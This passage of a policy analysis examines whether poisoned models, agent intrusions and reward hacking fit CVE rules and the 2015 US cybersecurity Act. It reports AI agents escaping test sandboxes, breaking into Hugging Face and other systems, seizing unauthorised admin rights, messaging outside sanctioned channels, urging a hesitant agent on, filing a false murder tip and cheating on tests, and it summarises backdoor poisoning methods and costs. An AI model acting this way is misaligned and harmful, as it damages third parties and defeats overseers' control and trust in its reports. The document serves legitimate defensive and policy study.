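NVIDIA often prefers origin checks to an identifier. These checks work well against a swapped file, because its digital signature won't match the developer's. But they don't detect a model poisoned through its training data, because that file comes from the developer.

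An authority that accepts NVIDIA's exception still may not assign identifiers to models that researchers poison on purpose, including those in the experiments below. Rule 4.2.18 forbids identifiers for flaws that someone has built into a product for education or research.

### How much poison an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, as researchers used to assume. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data.

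Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The documents were meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The team measured this effect by how much less predictable the output became after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data, but the extra clean text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little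 difference.

However, gibberish is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate test, where a trigger switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

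In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poison. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model.

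The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
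|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These results came from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Documents that presented the attack as a chat transcript were much less effective, reaching 3.2 per cent for the file path in the largest model. This makes poisoned training data harder to filter, because ordinary prose is much harder to spot than a transcript.

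The 92.7 per cent figure took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested a rate 200 times lower, which came to 2,500 documents, so the main experiment must have used roughly half a million documents. At the lower rate, in a single training run, the rare string still produced a working command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document attack, which reliably produced gibberish. The two experiments differ in several other ways, but the comparison suggests that harmful behaviour on a real computer takes more poison than the 250-document attack used.

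Getting text into the training data is another hurdle. An attacker can buy expired web addresses that a public dataset still points to, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of one large image dataset this way at about $60. Comment sections are another route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment would end up in a training set by multiplying three numbers:

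- 3.4 per cent of the web pages they sampled had comments.
- When they simulated poisoned comments on those pages, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion to plain text.
- Of these, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for language and quality.

An attacker could poison about 0.13 per cent of all pages this way, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would mean trying about 190,000. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy to automate. Half a million poisoned pages would take more than 12 million comments, a major campaign that somebody might well notice.

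The evidence on model size is mixed. The command backdoor grew stronger in larger models. But when Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, later clean training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so neither trend reliably predicts what would happen in a frontier model.

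### What a CVE record would contain

There may be no CVE record yet that names a set of poisoned weights as the affected product. The nearest known records, such as those for the two loading flaws above, name libraries. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), found few documented cases of malicious models in public repositories. Its main examples are PyTorch and Pickle files that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face. An internet address associated with the files suggests that the threat was malicious code, not altered weights.

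This may be partly because a well-made backdoor is very hard to find. The poisoned agents scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. A numbering authority needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, and for a backdoor that usually means knowing the trigger.

Suppose a developer releases the weights of a model called Heron 2 and learns a year later that they contain the file-path trigger. Naming the affected product in a vulnerability record is simple, but writing the description is harder, because publishing the trigger lets defenders watch for it and also lets others try to use it. The risk is limited for this backdoor because the command fetches a script from an address that only the original attacker controls. But if a trigger switched off a model's refusals, anyone who read the record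 could use it.

Models that other companies have fine-tuned from Heron 2 are the biggest complication. If weights count as shared code under rule 4.2.13, these models belong in Heron 2's record. But fine-tuning changes the weights and may remove the backdoor. In the experiments above, one backdoor lasted through three further stages of training and another faded.

Somebody would have to test each derived model. Until then, the rules allow the record to list the model as "unknown", but authorities should resolve that status within a reasonable time.

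The record would probably list no fixed version. Graf and colleagues note that undoing this kind of poisoning may mean training a new model from scratch, and the developer may prefer to withdraw Heron 2. The lack of a fix doesn't rule out an identifier. The CVE Program already has a tag for products that no longer receive fixes, which would suit a withdrawn model. An identifier may even be more useful than usual, because the developer cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

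A record could also recommend ways to limit the damage. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, running the agent in an isolated environment, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the command.

### Bad data that nobody planted

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source collection, includes a report on a small language model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model gives the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" a biased rating that depends on the country, with India and Iraq as the examples. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, AVID classifies the problem under ethics, as bias and discrimination.

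This bias is a defect but probably not a CVE vulnerability. An unfair film rating doesn't expose data, tamper with a system or stop it from working, and a rule that ratings should be fair is not a security policy.

A flaw in a model can be a vulnerability even if no attacker interfered with its training. Most conventional vulnerabilities are honest mistakes, and the definition requires only that someone could exploit the flaw afterwards. For example, a face-recognition login might often confuse people from one ethnic group with one another because its training photographs included very few of them. One member of that group could then open a colleague's account. Rule 4.1.6, on imperfect detection, would be a weak defence for the supplier, because a login that regularly admits the wrong person within a whole group looks fundamentally ineffective for that group.

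Under the 2015 Act, the two models differ in much the same way. A pattern of errors that lets strangers through the login is a security vulnerability because the login is a security control. The film classifier's bias doesn't qualify, since the classifier protects nothing and its bias therefore cannot help anyone defeat a security control.

### Hashes, trigger phrases and lists of poisoned sources

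To warn other companies, Heron 2's developer could share a hash of the poisoned file, the trigger phrase or a list of the web pages that contained the poisoned data.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, which people can use to check whether another file is identical. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), which is not legally binding, lists file hashes among the typical observable features of a threat. As an example of sharing, it says a manufacturer may share malware that it finds on its network. The hash of a model file that carries malicious code is therefore a clear cyber threat indicator, and Krawczyk and colleagues print four such hashes.

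The hash of poisoned weights should also qualify as a threat indicator if triggering the backdoor threatens the security of a system. The backdoor is then an attribute of software that could help someone defeat a security control, and the hash identifies the software that has it. If the trigger only makes the model praise Boeing, the backdoor doesn't help anyone defeat a security control, so the hash is not an indicator.

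An ordinary hash changes completely if anyone fine-tunes the model or converts it to another format. Krawczyk and colleagues discuss similarity hashes, which are similar when the files are similar. These could find derived models, but they might also flag harmless models with the same clean ancestor, so they fit the Act's word "necessary" less well.

The trigger phrase is probably the easiest of the three to justify as a threat indicator. It is part of a method of exploiting a security vulnerability, like the text of a malicious database request. The file-path trigger also fits the item on methods that get a legitimate user to help an attacker unwittingly, because the user sets off the attack by mentioning one of their own folders. The developer would need to share only the pattern, not any real user's paths.

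A list of poisoned sources is the hardest to judge. The guidance names web addresses and domain names as typical indicators, but it is referring to pages that attack their visitors. A person can safely read a poisoned page, which does damage only if a developer trains a model on it. Posting the page could still be a cybersecurity threat, because it is an action through one system that may lead to an attack on another. The U.S. Code also defines a supply chain compromise as an incident that can happen at any point in a system's life cycle and that an adversary can use against the system. That definition doesn't expand the list of indicators, but it shows that Congress recognized that attacks can start before release.

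A list of pages written to plant a backdoor that runs commands on other people's computers probably qualifies. The exclusions for protected speech and for breaches of consumer terms weaken this argument, because a poisoned document may read like an ordinary technical note and a comment may break only a website's rules, but neither exclusion fits well when the author wrote the text to plant such a backdoor. A list of pages that promote one aircraft maker to future chatbots probably does not qualify, and neither does a list of pages that are merely wrong.

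## Is an AI agent's unprompted intrusion a cyber threat?

A person who uses a jailbreak or plants a backdoor wants something. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions that nobody seems to have wanted. During tests, their AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations that no person had chosen as targets. The agents were partly prompted, because they had instructions to hack something, but they were supposed to do it inside a closed environment.

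### What the agents did

The largest intrusion began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They left the test environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers at Hugging Face, which they inferred might host them.

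Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

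The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, which the first search had missed, and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in exercises built by an outside testing partner had left the model online.

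| Claude model | Who was affected | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Third parties that Anthropic has not named | Broke into their systems after failing to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems, one of them belonging to a security company | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked by the security company's system to enter its database |
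| Internal research model | One company, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Compromised an application, then stopped on concluding that the target was real |

Other testers have seen similar behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, on the live internet in 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. In the most serious case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

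Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes a more varied set of events. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms.

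The site's spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that in other cases, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data that the owner charged for. Government websites were among the targets, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

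### Does an "unauthorized effort" need a human?

Hugging Face found an AI agent in its systems and published a notice on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect that activity to its own tests until 20 July. For at least four days, Hugging Face could not tell whether a criminal was directing the agent. Would a warning to other companies during that time have qualified under the 2015 Act?

Much of the information about the intrusion would have counted as a cyber threat indicator whoever was responsible. The statutory list includes security vulnerabilities, such as a flaw in Hugging Face's software that let someone past its access controls, and methods of exploiting them. Whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent matters for the items that depend on the term "cybersecurity threat", mainly malicious reconnaissance and the catch-all for any other attribute of a threat. The names of the accounts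 that the agents used to store stolen credentials would probably fall under the catch-all.

A cybersecurity threat must be able to lead to "an unauthorized effort". On the narrowest reading, this phrase requires a human being who means to do harm, and the word "effort" gives that reading some support. But several neighbouring definitions in the U.S. Code specify a purpose or an adversary, while the definition of a cybersecurity threat mentions only an action. Malicious reconnaissance must have the purpose of discerning vulnerabilities, a ransomware attack must aim to extort a payment, and a supply chain compromise is something that "an adversary" can use. This contrast is at best suggestive evidence against the narrow reading, because Congress gathered these definitions from several laws.

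On a more natural reading, the agent must have been trying to do the thing that harms security, but need not have meant harm. Someone who steals customer records to sell them has no particular wish to damage confidentiality either. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, and they took private data to get them. They worked at it for days and divided the work among themselves, which is an effort in the ordinary sense whether or not a language model can intend anything.

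Authorisation is simpler because it has to come from the system's owner. Hugging Face gave none, and OpenAI couldn't authorise entry to another company's servers by telling the agents to solve a test. In written reasoning included in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

Whether an agent's intrusion counts as a cyber threat should not depend on what the agent knew, because a victim with only server logs cannot determine that. Even Anthropic, with complete records, needed weeks to reach a tentative view of what its model Mythos 5 believed. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this at face value. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs. Its researchers had rerun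 the model from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The Act also covers defensive measures against a "suspected" threat, which suggests that Congress did not expect companies to establish who was behind an attack before responding. For the system's owner, the better reading is that an agent's intrusion is a cybersecurity threat even if no person intended it. No US court or agency seems to have ruled on the question.

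### What counts as an "incident"

If a court required the attacker to be human, Hugging Face could still rely on the definition of an incident. That definition covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information without lawful authority, so the intrusion qualifies regardless of how the agents are described.

The word "imminently" extends the definition to near misses. In July, agents replaced a trusted file in one of OpenAI's internal stores with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran the substitute, but a routine restart could have launched it. That plausibly counts as imminent danger. The separate federal incident-reporting law in the U.S. Code is narrower, because its definition of "cyber incident" excludes an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually" puts a system at risk.

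The phrase "without lawful authority" presumably excludes things like a search under a warrant or an owner taking a server down for maintenance. It is harder to apply when a company's own agents damage its own systems. In May, OpenAI's agents began to exchange messages through Artifactory, an internal store for software packages. OpenAI had given them access to Artifactory but had not approved using it for messages, which is closer to employees chatting in a shared spreadsheet than to a break-in. By late June, agents had taken administrator privileges that nobody had granted, and on 4 July their heavy activity took the service down. The outage was clearly an incident. It would be less clear if the agents had only sent too many permitted requests.

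The definition of an incident is a limited fallback because it supports only one item on the list of indicators, the harm that an incident causes. On this basis alone, Hugging Face could describe the data that the agents took but could not share which accounts they had operated from.

The false murder tip falls outside both definitions. The police site invites anyone to submit a tip, so the agent did not defeat any control, and the only control the tip encountered, the spam filter, worked. A person who submitted the same tip would not have committed an intrusion. Officers who run a public tip line know that some tips will be false, which weakens the argument that this one threatened the integrity of the police's information. The harm is to investigators' time and the victim's family, not to an information system.

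Getting paid data without paying for it is harder to classify. If the agent defeats a technical control on who can read the data, that is an attack on confidentiality and probably a cybersecurity threat. If the agent only broke a rule in the seller's consumer terms, for instance by using a free trial more often than allowed, the exclusion for such breaches would apply.

### Is the model's tendency part of the threat?

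The developer of an agent has information that the victim lacks. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat in complex ways had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. OpenAI regards the agents' persistence when stuck, along with reward hacking, as a main cause of the intrusion.

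To be indicators, such facts must be attributes of a cybersecurity threat and "necessary to describe or identify" it. A threat is an action, so its attributes are facts about that action, such as what the agents used, where they operated from and what they were after. Security companies describe human hacking groups in much the same way, including the kinds of victim a group prefers. There is therefore a good case that the agents' search for test answers is an attribute. A company that hosts such answers can use that fact to judge its exposure.

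There is a weaker case for treating the rise in cheating during training as a threat indicator. It would not help Hugging Face recognise or block anything. Another AI developer might find it more useful than any list of accounts, but it looks like background under the Act because it explains how the agents came to behave as they did and does not help anyone identify what they did.

Simulated tests give developers a third kind of information. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a real simulation and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The rate was about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These tests put no outside system at risk, so the rates do not describe any unauthorised effort.

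A developer could argue that merely running an agent with this tendency is an action that "may result in" an unauthorised effort. The Act would then cover the test results, but every customer who runs such an agent would also be the source of a cybersecurity threat.

The Act's definition of a security vulnerability fits a flaw in the test environment better than it fits a model's tendency to break out of one. The definition covers "any attribute" of software that could help to defeat a security control. Read literally, that includes the tendency, but it also includes the main function of any password-cracking program, and nobody would call such a program a vulnerability in the systems it attacks. The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's exercises online was a defect in a process or procedure, which the Act expressly includes, and it defeated the isolation meant to contain the models.

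Much of what a developer knows is easy to classify. After Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, Anthropic gave PyPI's administrators "the relevant indicators". These would have qualified as threat indicators if a criminal had uploaded the package, and they are just as useful to a defender when a model did it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor the company has built that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment. If an escape attempt is a cybersecurity threat, the monitor is a defensive measure and its design can be shared as one.

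### Which parts can have a CVE identifier

The CVE Program gives identifiers to flaws and not to events, so an authority would have to take each intrusion apart.

| Part of the event | Identifier? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Artifactory, which the agents used to leave OpenAI's test environment | Yes | Other customers run the product, and its supplier can fix it |
| A Linux flaw that agents used inside OpenAI's network | It had one already, CVE-2026-53362 | The flaw was public before the agents used it |
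| Flaws in Hugging Face's own service | Probably | A hosted service open to the public can qualify |
| Weak passwords, and credentials that users had left exposed | No | The mistake is a customer's, unless the product came with the weak password |
| The malicious package on PyPI | No | The rules bar identifiers for general-purpose malicious code |
| Accidental internet access in Anthropic's tests | Almost certainly not | Somebody set up a private environment wrongly |
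| The model's tendency to attack real systems | Doubtful | It may breach a security policy, but it is hard to fix as a unit |

The flaws in conventional software are easy to classify. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaws to the supplier, JFrog. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (JFrog, 2026) presents them as previously unknown flaws in JFrog's own product. Artifactory flaws get identifiers in the normal way. One example is CVE-2026-82329, which attackers began to exploit within days of its disclosure, according to *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026). It is not known to be one of the flaws that OpenAI's agents used. For a customer who runs Artifactory, it makes no difference whether a person or an agent found the flaw first.

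The Linux flaw shows both the value and the limits of an identifier. OpenAI, like everyone else, could learn from it that machines with the old version needed an update. The agents had the same information, and they used a publicly available attack on a machine that still had the flaw.

The model's tendency fits the policy clause of the CVE definition better than a jailbreak does. That clause covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, and a rule that test agents must not reach the internet is a security policy. The tendency fits the weakness clause badly, because that clause requires a flaw that somebody can exploit, and nobody exploited the model when it broke into other people's software in these events.

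However, somebody could exploit this tendency in future. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent paused because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, and another then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An outsider who could post such a message might steer the agents into an attack. That would be a form of prompt injection, and a numbering authority could treat it as one.

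The other CVE rules are less favourable to assigning an identifier. OpenAI's research model was never publicly available, so the CVE Program recommends against assigning identifiers to its flaws. Opus 4.7 is publicly available, but an authority would still need to say what the supplier could fix. Anthropic found no single root cause when it investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Much of the flaw, if it is one, therefore comes from how the model is run, so a record that named only the model would mislead readers.

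### A new kind of attacker, or a failed test?

OpenAI provides much of the argument for treating such agents as a new kind of threat actor, the security industry's term for whoever is behind an attack. In its technical report, it calls the events the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The agents found new flaws, built attacks that exploited them, expanded their access and moved from one system to the next, as skilled human intruders do. When OpenAI removed some of their access, they found other ways in. Agents from a different internal model later regained administrator privileges using material the earlier agents had left behind.

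To the victim, an AI agent's unprompted intrusion looks almost the same as a deliberate attack. Hugging Face had to detect the intruder, shut it out and replace stolen credentials, and it began doing so before it learned whose agent it was. OpenAI expects criminals to build similar groups of agents and use them deliberately, and those attacks may leave the same traces in a victim's logs as an accident. If a sharing system accepted reports of one kind and refused the other, defenders would have to distinguish between incidents that look the same to them.

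Those who object to calling the intrusion a cyber threat say that the label leaves out the developer's role. Threat actor reports list what to block, on the assumption that no reader controls the actor. Here the developer, OpenAI, could have stopped the attacker at any time. It chose the test, removed the safeguards and set tasks that may have had no solution. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what this meant. These facts would help the next laboratory more than a list of indicators, which would include none of them.

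The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states the objection directly, saying the cause of the Claude incidents "was not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if its partner's exercises had been offline as intended. Opus 4.7 also became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, whereas a deliberate intruder would probably carry on.

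But "misconfiguration" can also hide the cause. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Two months later, it had changed its view and described two forms of misalignment in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness about harm in pursuit of the task. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the break-ins without correcting either, and customers deliberately give the same models internet access.

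The objection is therefore good advice to developers but a weak reading of the 2015 Act. The Act's definitions determine what companies may share under its protection. They don't assign blame, so calling an agent's intrusion a cybersecurity threat doesn't excuse the company that ran the agent. The main risk of the label is that a developer might share its list of accounts and packages, consider that enough, and keep the training history to itself.

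### How companies and authorities classified the events

From the start, OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion in security terms. The company called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By late August, OpenAI had also called it a "warning shot" about dangerous actions "that no human directed" and listed reward hacking among the patterns of misalignment behind it. Anthropic's description changed from operational failure to misalignment, and its October report used the milder phrase "unintended model actions".

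ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber response team, treated the OpenAI case as an ordinary subject for a security bulletin. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes a model that "escaped control" during safety testing and got past its containment. It adds that the incident affected more outside organisations than OpenAI had first reported.

The Philadelphia police focused more on Anthropic than on how to classify the agent. They criticised the company for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and reminded it that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that they also want AI companies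 to "take all appropriate steps necessary" to restrict their models. The tip was the least technical of these events, the only one that a US police force is known to have complained about, and the only one that falls outside both the CVE rules and the 2015 Act.

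## Do reward hacking and emergent misalignment fit any of the definitions?

OpenAI names reward hacking as one cause of the intrusion at Hugging Face. A developer can find reward hacking in training records or a laboratory test months before such an incident. That finding is harder to fit into the definitions than an intrusion, because there may be no attacker, no victim and no product available outside the company.

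### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that bad advice can also cause it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

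The insecure code alone does not explain the broad misalignment. Most of it disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model, but it also occurs in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered the alignment of all four models tested, based on their answers to eight open-ended questions, each asked 30 times.

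The security-course result would make it hard to write a CWE entry for this mistake, because the harmful and harmless training sets contain the same insecure code, and a reviewer couldn't tell them apart by searching for it. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, that sometimes reveals misalignment before it appears in the model's answers. This could help a developer catch a misaligned model, but it wouldn't identify the mistake that caused the misalignment.

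### From cheating to wider misconduct

Reward hacking can have a similar effect. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained to cheat openly also misbehaved more on unrelated prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder effect, in which reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

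In a larger experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulations based on the real intrusions of 2026, Hacker-Opus stole credentials and attacked outside companies' infrastructure to get an answer key, even after it had described the targets as real. The version they started from never did this. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader (the automated process that scores a model's output).

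Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the same preoccupation with the grader in models that nobody had set out to corrupt. A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does whatever scores well behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore had to separate the two motives:

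1. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
2. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.
3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. A large difference means that the model's beliefs about the grader control its behaviour.

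They did this with two checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the late checkpoint's odds were about 6.7 in one condition and 0.1 in the other. Højmark and colleagues use odds for their main coding measurements because a percentage already near 0 or 100 can move only slightly closer to that limit.

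The run trained only capabilities, not safety, so these figures are a poor guide to the o3 that customers used. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download. The grader's supposed preferences shifted that model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that other people had trained to cheat.

### Cheating by a released model

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best-documented case of reward hacking in a product. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

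The cheating made the test results almost useless. METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

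Other coding models do similar things. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that the leading models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Which CVE rule excludes which finding

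Most reward hacking does not meet the weakness clause of the CVE definition, because it involves no attacker. It benefits only the model and harms the developer, who wanted honest work. The policy clause is also a poor fit, because "Solve the task without cheating" is a rule about the quality of work. If that rule counted as a security policy, every poorly made product would count as vulnerable.

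| Model | Rules that stand in the way | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code | 4.1.2, 4.2.18 | Malicious answers harm no system; researchers built the model for a study |
| Hacker-Opus | 4.1.2, 4.2.10, 4.2.18 | It attacked only simulations, was never public and learned to cheat by design |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 4.1.2, 4.2.10 | A broken promise has no security impact; the checkpoint was never public |
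| gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat | 4.1.2, 4.2.18 | Somebody created the flaw for research |
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 4.1.2 | It is public, and nobody planted the tendency |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | 4.1.2, with an exception | Any security impact is on the test environment |

Rule 4.1.2 (no security impact) is the only rule that applies to every row. For example, a chatbot that recommends bank robbery hasn't leaked or altered anything. The other two rules wouldn't apply if a company fine-tuned a model on carelessly collected code and sold it, but the model would still have to endanger someone's system or data to qualify.

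**Rule 4.2.10, on products that were never public,** excludes the o3 checkpoints and Hacker-Opus. This exclusion can be temporary. If a developer finds a tendency in a checkpoint and then releases a model from the same run, the rule no longer excludes that tendency, but somebody would have to show that it survived the remaining training.

**Rule 4.2.18 concerns flaws built for education or research.** Its example is WebGoat, a web application made deliberately insecure so that people could practise finding vulnerabilities. Hacker-Opus is a close parallel. The original GPT-4o experiment fits less well, because the researchers trained the model to write insecure code but did not plan the malicious opinions that came with it. Teams that now reproduce the effect do so on purpose, so the rule clearly covers their models.

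Sol's exploits are the exception in the table, because METR wanted its tests to stay hidden and a submission that reveals them causes a loss of confidentiality. However, the flaw is in the test environment, so a CVE identifier would apply to that environment and not to Sol, which is in the position of the visitor who attacks the online shop. If other organisations also use the testing software, its supplier should assign an identifier so that they know to update. Much reward hacking doesn't reveal a software flaw. For example, an agent that copies the answer from a file it has permission to open has exploited a badly designed test.

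### Why a tendency is not a threat indicator

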